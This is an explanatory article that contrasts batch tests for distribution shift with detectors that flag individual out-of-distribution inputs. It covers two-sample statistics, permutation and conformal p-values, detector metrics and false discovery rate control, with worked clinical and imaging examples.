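# Detecting a Shift in a Batch of Data and Detecting Individual Out-of-Distribution Inputs

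## What does each method ask?

A machine-learning model's test results are a reliable guide to its performance in use only while new inputs resemble the test data. Inputs can change when hospitals buy new scanners, cameras age, or the mix of customers or patients shifts. The model keeps returning predictions, usually without any sign of a problem. True labels would reveal its errors, but they often arrive late or never, so operators monitor the inputs instead.

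A batch test compares a batch of recent inputs, such as one day's traffic, with a reference set that represents normal conditions, and gives a single result for the whole batch. A per-input detector scores each input and flags those whose scores pass a threshold. Batch tests come from two-sample testing, a classical branch of statistics. Per-input detection grew out of work on outliers and novelties, and machine-learning researchers now mostly call it out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates that term to 2017.

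Both methods compare new data with old data, and both can raise an alarm. But they are used to answer different questions, and answering one often doesn't answer the other.

### Two null hypotheses

A distribution describes how often each possible input occurs. An operator can't observe a distribution directly, only samples from it. The reference set is a sample from a distribution *p*, and the batch is a sample from a distribution *q*, which may differ from *p*. Any such difference is a shift.

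A statistical test begins with a claim that it tries to reject, the null hypothesis. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, an experimental comparison of ways to detect shift, write the null hypothesis of a batch test as

H₀: *p* = *q*, against the alternative *p* ≠ *q*.

This one claim covers the whole batch, whether it holds fifty inputs or fifty thousand. For per-input detection, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state a separate claim about each input *x*ᵢ:

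H₀,ᵢ: *x*ᵢ came from *p*.

A batch of 10,000 inputs therefore brings 10,000 null hypotheses and 10,000 verdicts. An input for which the claim is false is an outlier.

Both methods reduce the data to a number and use it to compute a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.01 means that normal data would produce so extreme a result one time in a hundred, not that the batch has a 1% chance of being normal. The operator picks a cut-off in advance, often 0.05, and raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it. A larger p-value does not prove the null hypothesis, since the shift may be too small to detect or the batch may contain too little data to reveal it.

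The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability of an alarm when there is a shift or outlier to detect. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) uses power to evaluate shift detection. The false alarm rate and power are both measured per batch for a batch test and per input for a per-input detector. With a 5% false alarm rate, a daily batch test raises an alarm on one normal day in twenty, while a per-input detector flags one normal input in twenty, every day. Power is the chance of detecting a given shift from a given number of inputs for a batch test, and the share of outliers flagged for a per-input detector.

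Because a per-input detector makes many decisions per batch, it also needs an error measure that covers all its flags together. Bates and colleagues use the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are normal. In their example, a bank's system marks transactions as possible fraud. A person has to review each marked transaction and perhaps phone the customer, so the bank cares how many of them were ordinary.

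The per-input null hypothesis is hard to pin down. It concerns where an input came from, but the detector has only the input. Many inputs could have come from *p* or from some other distribution, and a detector can easily mistake a rare but normal input from a thinly covered part of *p* for an outlier. *TSRE* (2025), which proposes an OOD score for image classifiers, writes the null hypothesis with the set-membership sign, as if *p* had a boundary. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) explains that *p* generally has no boundary because density usually fades gradually. A region of "in-distribution" points exists only after someone has chosen a minimum density or a maximum distance from the data, and that choice is arbitrary. The monitor in that paper, built for models of tabular data, works on batches. A batch is in-distribution when its inputs come from the same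 distribution as the reference batches, so the definition needs no cut-off.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still defines the problem by an input's origin, but compares *p* with a whole family of possible alternatives. This formulation is cleaner, but it doesn't specify what the detector should measure. Common scores measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, or how unsure the model is about the label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that neither measure establishes whether the input came from a different distribution. The model can be unsure about a normal but ambiguous image, or confidently label one that came from elsewhere.

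### Two examples

Suppose a clinic uses a model to read scans. In the reference set, 10% of patients have a certain disease. Some months later, 20% do, perhaps because a nearby practice has started referring its difficult cases. The scanner is the same, and healthy and diseased scans each look as they did before. Statisticians call this a label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change while the appearance of each class stays fixed. Since diseased and healthy scans differ, the overall distribution of scans changes too.

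The clinic needs a batch test because only the proportions of diseased and healthy scans have changed. Taken literally, the per-input null hypothesis is false for every scan in the new batch, because they all came from *q*, but this can't be seen in any single scan. A diseased scan from the new batch looks like the diseased scans that already make up a tenth of the reference set, so a detector of unusual images has nothing to flag.

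Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, studied shifts of this type by altering the mix of patients in sets of retinal images. They consider conventional outlier detection unsuitable because no single image is atypical. Their model for diabetic eye disease detected between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patients' ethnic group. A clinic whose patients came mostly from a group with a low detection rate would therefore get worse results, even if the model hadn't changed.

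In the other example, ten strange inputs sit among 10,000 normal ones. They might be images of something the model never met in training, or files that a faulty device has corrupted. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, give a convenient way to write such a batch, as a mixture:

*q* = (1 − β)*p* + β*v*,

where *v* is the distribution of the strange inputs and β is the contamination fraction, here about 0.1%. Strictly, *q* differs from *p*, and the batch null hypothesis is false. But the ten inputs barely move any summary of the whole batch, and a batch test will probably pass it.

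Here a per-input detector is the right tool, provided that its score separates the ten from ordinary inputs. It also identifies which inputs the operator should look at, which an alarm from a batch test would not do. Rabanser and colleagues state that their framework cannot decide whether a given sample is in- or out-of-distribution. At most, they can train a classifier to distinguish reference data from new data and rank the inputs by how confidently it assigns them to the new data.

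### AUROC and FPR95

Papers on per-input detection mostly report two figures, one of which is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold or on how rare outliers are.

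FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector labels 95% of the positive class as positive, then measures how much of the other class it also labels as positive. Papers differ on which class is positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, counts normal inputs as positive, and so does the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022). *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) counts outliers as positive, in line with the work it compares itself against. Switching the positive class changes what FPR95 measures, but it doesn't change AUROC as long as the direction of the score is switched too.

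For example, if the suspicion scores of normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of outliers follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the AUROC is 91% under either convention.

| Positive class | Threshold | What FPR95 measures | FPR95 here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | Accepts 95% of normal inputs | Share of outliers that pass as normal | 25% |
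| Outliers | Catches 95% of outliers | Share of normal inputs that get a flag | 61% |

The detector and the data are the same in both rows. Without the convention, an FPR95 figure cannot be compared with others. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) observe in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that there has been comparatively little discussion of how to evaluate OOD detectors. The wording can confuse even a careful reader. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of outliers that pass as normal, then describes it as a guide to the model's "propensity for false alarms". To anyone monitoring a model, such an outlier is a missed detection, the opposite of a false alarm.

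A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many outliers. The detector in the calculation has an AUROC of 91%, but it misses a quarter of the outliers when its threshold is set to flag 5% of normal inputs.

### Why the two get confused

Part of the trouble is that the two problems coincide when a batch contains only one input. The only evidence on whether *p* = *q* is then whether that input looks as if it came from *p*. Rabanser and colleagues note in passing that with a single test example their problem "simplifies to anomaly detection". But one input has no proportions, so it can't reveal the clinic's shift, which is only a change in proportions. Dadalto and colleagues compare the two tests and conclude that single-sample detection suits anomalies but is poorly adapted to distribution shift.

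The distinction is even less clear for very small batches. *CADet* (2022) applies a two-sample test to sets of 3 to 20 images and detects unfamiliar sets well. It then uses a separate method for single images, because an operator can seldom assume that all the images in a set come from one distribution.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) observes that researchers use the names of these fields interchangeably and often overlook the differences. Researchers who do distinguish the terms define them differently. For Bates and colleagues, an outlier is a point that did not come from the reference distribution. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) defines an outlier as a low-probability sample that did come from it, a rare but normal input, and reserves "anomaly" for cases like a zebra among horses. In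 that survey, OOD detection means finding inputs that belong to none of the training classes. A badly blurred photograph of a horse would not qualify, though it might well be an outlier by Bates and colleagues' definition.

"Drift" is also used inconsistently, and many writers apply it to any shift. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), "concept drift" has a narrower meaning, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs while the distribution of inputs stays the same. A batch test on inputs alone cannot detect that change, because *p* = *q* remains true. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025), a paper on a different subject, describes concept drift as a shift in the test data and lists it beside OOD samples as one of two kinds of anomaly, which groups a property of a whole distribution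 with a property of a single input. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal warn that such loose usage may lead people to believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data when the progress holds only in limited cases.

DataEval, a toolkit for checking the data that goes into machine-learning models, keeps the two tasks separate. Its documentation page, *Distribution Shift*, says that drift detection applies to the population and OOD detection to the individual sample. Operators need both, it adds, because a batch with a few anomalies can still pass the drift test. Two of the toolkit's detectors, one for each task, share the same scoring component, but users who want both kinds of monitoring still train two separate instances.

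An undated blog post by Arthur, a company that sells a model-monitoring platform, conflates the two tasks. To explain data drift, it compares the ages in today's data with those in the training data, and it calls the detection of such changes "out-of-distribution detection". It then recommends modeling where the training data is dense and where it is sparse, uses that model to score a single point far from all the others, and calls this point "out of distribution" as well. The post doesn't explain how to combine the scores of single points into a verdict on the day's data. A monitor built as described, which flags each point in a sparse region, would miss the change at the clinic, because every new scan there falls where earlier scans fell.

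## What does a batch test establish?

In a batch test, the operator chooses a representation (the numbers that stand for each input) and computes a statistic that grows with the difference between the reference set and the batch. The operator then converts the statistic to a p-value and raises an alarm if the p-value is at or below a cut-off, α. The representation and the statistic determine which shifts the test can find, and the p-value and the cut-off limit false alarms.

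### From inputs to a statistic

Batch tests seldom work well on raw inputs. A greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 dimensions, according to Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation of an open-source monitoring library. With so many dimensions, the distance between two inputs is a poor measure of their similarity. Operators therefore compress the inputs first. Rabanser and colleagues tried principal components analysis (which keeps the directions in which the data vary most), random projections, and autoencoders (networks that learn to compress an input and rebuild it). They also used the outputs of the monitored classifier, either its probabilities for all the classes or only the class it predicts. For text, Seldon recommends embeddings, which are vectors that a language model computes to represent a passage.

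If the representation is a single number, the usual statistic is Kolmogorov–Smirnov. Let *F*ₚ(*z*) be the share of reference inputs with a value of at most *z*, and *F*_q(*z*) the same share in the batch. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

*Z* = max over *z* of |*F*ₚ(*z*) − *F*_q(*z*)|.

If 30% of the reference patients and 45% of the new ones are 50 or younger, and no other age gives a wider gap, *Z* is 0.15. Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) explain in *MAGDiff*, which proposes a new representation, that when *p* = *q*, the distribution of *Z* doesn't depend on *p* and approaches a known curve for large samples. Software can therefore compute an approximate p-value from a formula.

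With *K* numbers per input, the operator runs *K* such tests and applies the Bonferroni correction, which allows an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/*K*. For 32 numbers and α = 0.05, that cut-off is 0.0016. Each test has at most an α/*K* chance of a false alarm, so the chance that any of them raises one is at most α, however closely the numbers are related. When they are closely related, the correction is stricter than necessary. Seldon puts the resulting false alarm rate at up to *K* times lower than intended, which reduces the power to detect a real shift. Separate tests also miss changes in the relationships between the numbers. For example, they would miss a shift in which two yes-or-no features always agree in the reference set but always disagree in the batch, if each feature is "yes" half the time in both.

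Rabanser and colleagues use the chi-squared test to compare predicted classes. Suppose the model at the clinic flags 90% of diseased scans and 5% of healthy ones. When the disease rate goes from 10% to 20%, the share of flagged scans goes from 13.5% to 22%. The model would then flag 54 of 400 old scans and 88 of 400 new ones. If the flagged share were the same in both sets, the expected count would be 71 in each. The test adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the flagged and unflagged scans in both sets. The total here is 9.9, with a p-value of about 0.002.

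Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers jointly. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it through a family of smooth functions. Each function has an average under *p* and an average under *q*, and MMD is the largest difference between the two averages that any function in the family achieves. The function that achieves it, called the witness function, is high where *p* is denser and low where *q* is denser. Nobody has to search the family one function at a time. For families built from a kernel *k*(*x*, *y*), a measure of how similar two inputs are, the answer is

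MMD² = E *k*(*x*, *x*′) + E *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 E *k*(*x*, *y*),

where E denotes an average, *x* and *x*′ are independent draws from *p*, and *y* and *y*′ are independent draws from *q*. In words, this is the average similarity within the reference distribution, plus the average similarity within the batch distribution, minus twice the average similarity across them. If *p* = *q*, inputs resemble those of the other set as much as those of their own, and the terms cancel. In practice the operator averages over all pairs of inputs at hand, so the cost rises with the square of their number.

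The kernel determines which differences between *p* and *q* MMD can detect. The common Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, MMD is zero only when *p* = *q*. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, MMD is also zero whenever *p* and *q* have the same means and variances (and the same correlations, if each input contains several numbers), even if one has much heavier tails.

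Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, train a classifier to tell reference inputs from batch inputs. The operator labels the reference inputs 0 and an equal number of batch inputs 1, shuffles them, and holds some out. The classifier is trained on the rest, and its accuracy on the held-out inputs is the test statistic. If *p* = *q*, no classifier can beat guessing, and the number of correct answers among *n* held-out inputs behaves like the number of heads in *n* coin tosses. With 1,000 held-out inputs, 540 correct answers give a p-value of about 0.006. The classifier learns its own representation, but the inputs used to train it can't be used for the test itself. A more flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training data.

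### A permutation test by hand

MMD has no simple formula for its p-value, because its distribution under the null hypothesis depends on *p*. Gretton and colleagues set their thresholds with conservative worst-case bounds or with large-sample approximations. Rabanser and colleagues use a permutation test, which works for any statistic. If the batch has not shifted, the labels "reference" and "batch" are arbitrary, so the statistic computed with the real labels should be typical of the values computed with shuffled labels.

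Take four reference images with brightness readings of 1, 3, 4 and 6, and four new ones with 5, 7, 8 and 10. The averages are 3.5 and 7.5, so the difference is 4. There are 70 ways to divide eight readings into two labeled groups of four. Only four of them give a difference of at least 4 in either direction:

| Labeled "reference" | Labeled "batch" | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 10 | 4.5 |
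| 1, 3, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 8, 10 | 4.0 (the real division) |
| 5, 7, 8, 10 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | −4.0 |
| 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | −4.5 |

The p-value is 4/70, or 0.057, which is just too high for an alarm at α = 0.05. If the readings 5 and 6 had changed places, only two divisions would have been as extreme, so the p-value would have been 0.029, low enough for an alarm. With three images on each side there are only 20 divisions, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 and the test can't raise an alarm at α = 0.05.

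For 100 inputs on each side, the number of possible divisions has 59 digits, so software draws a random selection of *w* relabelings. If *B* of them give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (*B* + 1)/(*w* + 1). The added 1 counts the real labeling, which is one of the possible labelings. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns against the more obvious estimate *B*/*w*, which often raises the false alarm rate. With 100 relabelings, *B* is zero about once in 101 normal batches, and a p-value of zero passes any cut-off. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, add that the error can become severe with a Bonferroni correction. For 32 independent features with 100 relabelings each, the false alarm rate would be about 27% instead of 5%. The correct formula avoids this, but it needs about 640 relabelings for any p-value to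 reach the corrected cut-off of 0.0016.

### The guarantee

Inputs are exchangeable if reordering them, including moving them between the reference set and the batch, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the reference and batch inputs are exchangeable, a permutation test raises a false alarm with probability at most α per batch.

The proof in Hemerik and Goeman uses the same reasoning as the example. Given the eight readings, all 70 divisions were equally likely to be the real one, and the rule raises an alarm for at most a share α of them. Here it raises an alarm for 2 of the 70, so the false alarm rate is 2.9%, below the permitted 5%. The same argument applies to any set of readings, so it needs no assumption about the shape of *p*, the choice of statistic or the size of the batch. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in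 Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) describes this validity at every sample size as the particular strength of permutation tests.

An operator can lose the guarantee by training the representation on the reference set. An autoencoder trained on the reference images may compress them slightly better than new images, and the test then detects the difference between training data and new data. Seldon therefore advises using two separate sets of normal data, one to train the compression and one as the reference set.

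A measure of difference without a calibrated cut-off does not control the rate of false alarms. The population stability index, for example, compares the shares of inputs that fall into a set of bins, and operators commonly judge the result by a rule of thumb. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a study of false alarms in continuous monitoring, found that the index raised false alarms on nearly all of 30 days when batches held fewer than about 200 inputs. Even a valid test limits the chance of a false alarm only for a single batch, so false alarms add up when an operator tests every day.

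### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm is evidence that *p* and *q* differ somewhere. It doesn't identify the inputs responsible, and the p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference, because it also depends on how much data went into the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the classifier test that shows how strong this effect is. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, its power with *n* held-out inputs is approximately

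Φ( (ε√*n* − *c*/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *c* is 1.645 for α = 0.05. Suppose the classifier can tell new inputs from old ones only 50.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The test detects that difference 9% of the time with 1,000 held-out inputs, 26% of the time with 10,000, and 94% of the time with 100,000. With a million, an alarm is practically certain. Real data almost never match an old sample exactly, so a service with heavy traffic can expect alarms over differences too small to matter to anyone.

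The classifier's accuracy indicates the size of the shift better than the p-value does. To learn where the distributions differ, Lopez-Paz and Oquab also suggest looking at the inputs the classifier assigns most confidently and the features it relies on. These clues can mislead, and α does not measure their reliability. At the clinic, the best possible classifier would give each diseased scan a two-in-three chance of being new, because diseased scans are twice as common in the new data. It would rank them above the healthy scans, though each looks like the diseased scans in the reference set. Its accuracy would be only 55%, even though the shift doubled the share of diseased scans.

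Detecting a shift does not establish whether it harms the model. Rabanser and colleagues note that distributions shift constantly in practice and that many of the changes are benign.

### What a pass leaves open

When a test raises no alarm, a difference may still exist. Gretton and colleagues prove that no two-sample test is guaranteed to find every difference with a fixed amount of data. For example, draw 10,000 values from a continuous distribution *p*, and let *q* be the uniform distribution over those values. The two are very different, since *q* can never produce a value outside its list. But about 60% of batches of 100 draws from *q* contain no repeats, and a batch without repeats is just a sample of 100 from *p*. A good test will find any given difference if the samples are large enough, but the size needed depends on the difference. A low false alarm rate is not evidence of power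 either. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, MMD raised few false alarms with batches of 200 but also missed a strong drift almost every time.

A batch that passes the test can still contain out-of-distribution inputs. Ten such inputs among 10,000 can change the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic by at most 0.001. With an equally large reference set, the statistic must reach about 0.019 for the test to detect a shift at the 5% significance level.

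The representation can also discard the difference between *p* and *q*. The test compares the distributions of the compressed inputs. If these differ, *p* and *q* must differ too, so an alarm is also evidence of a shift in the original inputs. But *p* and *q* can differ even when the compressed distributions match, because many inputs compress to the same numbers. Rabanser and colleagues concede that anyone could easily construct a shift that their compression would hide. They suspect that such shifts are very rare unless somebody designs them, and they don't offer their method as a defense against an adversary.

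Even without an adversary, a representation can weaken a shift until the test misses it. A classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs learns to ignore the color cast of a failing camera, so its outputs may hardly change when the camera fails. Arnal and colleagues point out that each layer of a network may lose information about the input, so they use an inner layer instead of the outputs and measure how far its activity is from the average for each class. On several sets of images, this representation revealed changes in the inputs better than the classifier's outputs did, often by a wide margin. They give no bound on how much of a shift the representation preserves.

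They expected no real gain over the outputs for label shifts, such as the one at the clinic, and found none. The outputs are already the network's best summary of the classes. Rabanser and colleagues cite a proof by Lipton and colleagues that the outputs are enough to detect a label shift if the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. This matrix shows how often the classifier gives each prediction for each true class. With two classes, it is invertible unless the model flags diseased and healthy scans equally often. Seldon warns that with text embeddings, what the test can detect depends on how the language model was trained.

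### Correlated inputs

Frames from one video resemble each other, as do the slices of one patient's scan. Such inputs are not exchangeable with those from other videos or patients, even if nothing has shifted. Random relabeling scatters each patient's slices across both groups, which makes the groups more alike than two sets of different patients would be, so the real division looks extreme by comparison.

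Correlation between samples can greatly increase a batch test's false alarm rate. Suppose the reference set and the batch each contain 50 slices from each of 20 patients, and any two slices from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5 in some feature. A permutation test that shuffles the slices and compares the feature's average in the two sets would raise a false alarm about 70% of the time at α = 0.05.

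Experiments confirm the problem. In *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014), both samples had the same distribution, but at least one came from an algorithm in which each draw depends on the previous one. The permutation test's false alarm rate was far above α. With sounds of a kind studied in pitch perception research, the test rejected the null hypothesis almost every time. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) found the same weakness in a related test for dependence among three variables, whose false alarm rate rose as the correlation over time grew stronger.

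Both papers recommend the wild bootstrap, which replaces the shuffling with random weights that are correlated over time, so that the simulated statistics preserve the dependence in the data. In the 2014 experiments, one version restored the intended false alarm rate, while another still produced too many false alarms. A simpler remedy is to shuffle whole patients instead of slices. If the patients are exchangeable, the guarantee holds again, but the sample size is then 20 patients instead of 1,000 slices.

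### Expected changes of context

Some alarms are correct but unwanted. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, ran a drift detector on 45 sets of fault-free data, 15 from each of three levels of demand. The detector raised an alarm on 29 of them, which looks like a false alarm rate of 64%. But its reference data came from one level of demand only, and on the 15 sets from that level it raised no alarm. All 29 alarms came from the other two levels, where the data did differ from the reference set. (Fifteen sets are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a rate as high as 18% would still be compatible with no alarms.)

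Many systems have regular changes of this kind. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a camera that photographs animals day and night. A batch from one night contains no daytime images, so an ordinary test against the full reference set raises an alarm every night. Operators often respond by making the test less sensitive, which also makes it miss the changes they want to find.

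Their alternative is to record a context *c* for each input, such as the time of day, and to test a narrower null hypothesis: for every context that occurs in the batch,

*p*(*x* | *c*) = *q*(*x* | *c*).

Night images may be more common than before, but they must look like earlier night images. To compute the statistic, the method sets aside some of the batch's contexts, perhaps a quarter. For each one, it estimates an MMD that gives weight only to inputs with similar contexts, then averages the estimates.

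Ordinary shuffling would give the wrong p-value because it would put daytime images into the night batch. The method instead estimates the propensity score, which is the probability that an input with context *c* belongs to the batch, and randomly assigns each input to the batch with that probability. The relabeled batches again consist of night images, and they show how large the statistic becomes when only the context differs.

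This test relies on an estimated propensity score, so it lacks the exact guarantee that the permutation test has. It also needs every context in the batch to occur in the reference set. Without earlier night images, for example, the test has nothing to compare new ones with. The recorded context also has to account for all the changes that the operator wants to permit. If rain is harmless but nobody records it, a rainy night can still cause an alarm.

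In simulations, even a slight narrowing of the context made ordinary tests "wildly uncalibrated", while the context-aware test kept its intended false alarm rate. Cobb and Van Looveren also tried comparing the batch with a part of the reference set chosen to match the batch's contexts. This simpler method worked well when the context was a single number that the operator could observe, but it failed on photographs when the context was the model's predicted probabilities for six classes. The context-aware test stayed calibrated on the photographs, and it had more power than an ordinary MMD test when only one or two of the six classes had changed.

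The choice of context determines which shifts the test will not flag. Cobb and Van Looveren suggest the model's predictions as one possible context. The test would then allow a class to become more common as long as its members look the same. At the clinic, that choice would hide most of the shift, since the new scans resemble earlier scans with similar predictions. To detect that the share of sick patients has doubled, an operator has to leave the predictions out of the context.

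## What does a flag on a single input establish?

A flag on an input means that its score would be rare among normal inputs. The operator decides how rare by choosing the threshold, which requires few assumptions. But the probability that a flagged input is an outlier also depends on how well the score separates outliers from normal inputs and on how common outliers are, and the operator usually knows neither.

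### From a score to a flag

Many detectors reuse the classifier they protect. For an input *x*, the network computes a list of features *e*(*x*) in its last layer but one. From these it computes one number per class, the logit *z*_c(*x*). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(*c* | *x*) = exp(*z*_c(*x*)) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ(*x*)).

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these, and a low value counts as suspicious. The scores in this section all run the other way, with high values suspicious, so the MSP score becomes

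*s*(*x*) = 1 − max over *c* of P(*c* | *x*).

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize cats, dogs and horses. An image with logits of 4, 1 and 0 gets a top probability of 0.94, so its maximum softmax probability (MSP) score, which is one minus the top probability, is 0.06. An image with logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 gets a top probability of 0.40 and a score of 0.60. Other scores use the largest logit, or the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when they are evenly spread. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, plain MSP still tends to match the best alternatives, even on the harder benchmarks.

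The Mahalanobis score ignores the probabilities and measures distance between features. From the training data, the operator estimates the average feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, in units of normal variation:

*s*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ_c).

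For two unrelated features with variances 4 and 1, an input four units from the average along the first feature scores 16/4 = 4, while an input four units from the average along the second scores 16/1 = 16, because normal inputs are rarely that far from the average along the second feature.

The detector flags an input when its score reaches a threshold. A score of 0.60 or 16 means little until the operator knows how often normal inputs score that high. Bates and colleagues point out that machine-learning detectors supply neither the distribution of scores for normal inputs nor a threshold that limits false alarms. The operator has to get both from additional normal data.

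### Conformal p-values

The operator sets aside *n* normal inputs that played no part in training the classifier or the score. This is the calibration set. The conformal p-value of a new input *x* is

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1).

An operator has nine calibration scores: 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.26 and 0.43. If a new input scores 0.30, two of the ten scores, including its own, are at least that high, so its p-value is 2/10, or 0.2. An input that scores 0.60 gets 1/10, the lowest p-value possible with nine calibration inputs. To flag inputs at a 1% false alarm rate, the operator needs at least 99 calibration inputs.

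The reasoning is the same as for the permutation test. If the new input is normal, it is exchangeable with the *n* calibration inputs, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks among the top *k* is *k*/(*n* + 1), so a normal input has at most a probability *t* of getting a p-value of *t* or less. This holds for any distribution and any score, as long as the calibration inputs, like the reference set of a batch test, are new to the model.

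The false alarm rate is an average over all normal inputs, and some of them trigger false alarms more often than others. Suppose scans of patients with a metal implant make up 2% of a clinic's normal scans. A detector that flags half of these and no other normal scans would have a false alarm rate of 1%. The p-value can't distinguish such rare but normal inputs from outliers, because it depends only on the rank of the score.

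### The luck of the calibration set

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. An operator has only one, and if it contains unusually few high scores, every later p-value comes out too low. To quantify this effect, Bates and colleagues use the known result that, at a cut-off of α, the actual false alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ) distribution across calibration sets, where ℓ is (*n* + 1)α rounded down.

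With 100 calibration inputs and a cut-off of 10%, the true rate of false alarms averages 9.9%, but about one calibration set in 18 gives a rate above 15%. Low cut-offs need more calibration data. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a cut-off of 1%, about 7% of calibration sets give a true rate above 1.5%. An operator with one of those sets should expect more than 150 false alarms, instead of 100, in every batch of 10,000 normal inputs.

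Bates and colleagues therefore construct p-values with a stronger property, calibration-conditional validity. The operator chooses a small risk δ, such as 10%. In at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, the chance that a normal input gets a p-value of *t* or less is at most *t*, for every *t* at once. The method achieves this by raising the ordinary p-values to allow for an unrepresentative calibration set.

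With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 10%, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. Without the adjustment, the detector flags an input at the 1% level if at most nine calibration inputs score at least as high. The adjustment lowers that limit to three, so the detector misses some outliers it would otherwise have caught.

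### Many flags at once

Even an exact 1% false alarm rate produces, on average, 100 false alarms in 10,000 normal inputs. The operator may therefore prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are normal. The standard tool is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995. For a batch of *m* inputs, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *k*α/*m*, then flags the *k* inputs with the smallest p-values.

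For example, take ten inputs and a target of 10%. The limits are then 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. The four smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.006, 0.024 and 0.056, and the other six exceed 0.1. The third is below its limit of 0.03, but the fourth is above its limit of 0.04 and the rest are also above theirs, so the procedure flags three inputs. By chance, about *mt* of *m* normal inputs have a p-value below *t*. If *k* inputs have p-values below *t*, the share of false flags among them is therefore roughly *mt*/*k*, and the procedure uses the loosest cut-off that keeps this ratio within the target.

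The original guarantee assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values are all computed from the same calibration set, so they tend to be too low or too high together. Bates and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds under this form of dependence, though the dependence can invalidate some methods of pooling the p-values into a verdict on the batch. The false discovery rate is at most α times the share of normal inputs in the batch. If many inputs are outliers, this is stricter than the operator asked for. Storey's correction estimates that share and relaxes the limits accordingly, and Bates and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate stays within α.

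A procedure that flags nothing has a false discovery rate of zero, so it can satisfy its guarantee while missing every outlier. With a target of 10% and 1,000 calibration inputs, this will almost certainly happen in the batch of ten outliers among 10,000 inputs, however extreme the outliers' scores are. The limit for the *k*-th smallest p-value is *k* × 0.00001, and no p-value can be lower than about 0.001, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 inputs score higher than the whole calibration set. On average, about ten normal inputs will do so, and even if all ten outliers do too, the total is far below 100.

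The false discovery rate is also an average, but over many batches. In a single batch, the actual share of flags that are false, called the false discovery proportion, can be much higher than the target. The guarantee also fails if the operator tries a target of 5%, gets too few flags, and moves to 10%. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) address both problems in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*. They compute an upper limit on the false discovery proportion that holds at all cut-offs simultaneously, with a probability such as 90%, so the operator can choose the cut-off after seeing the flags.

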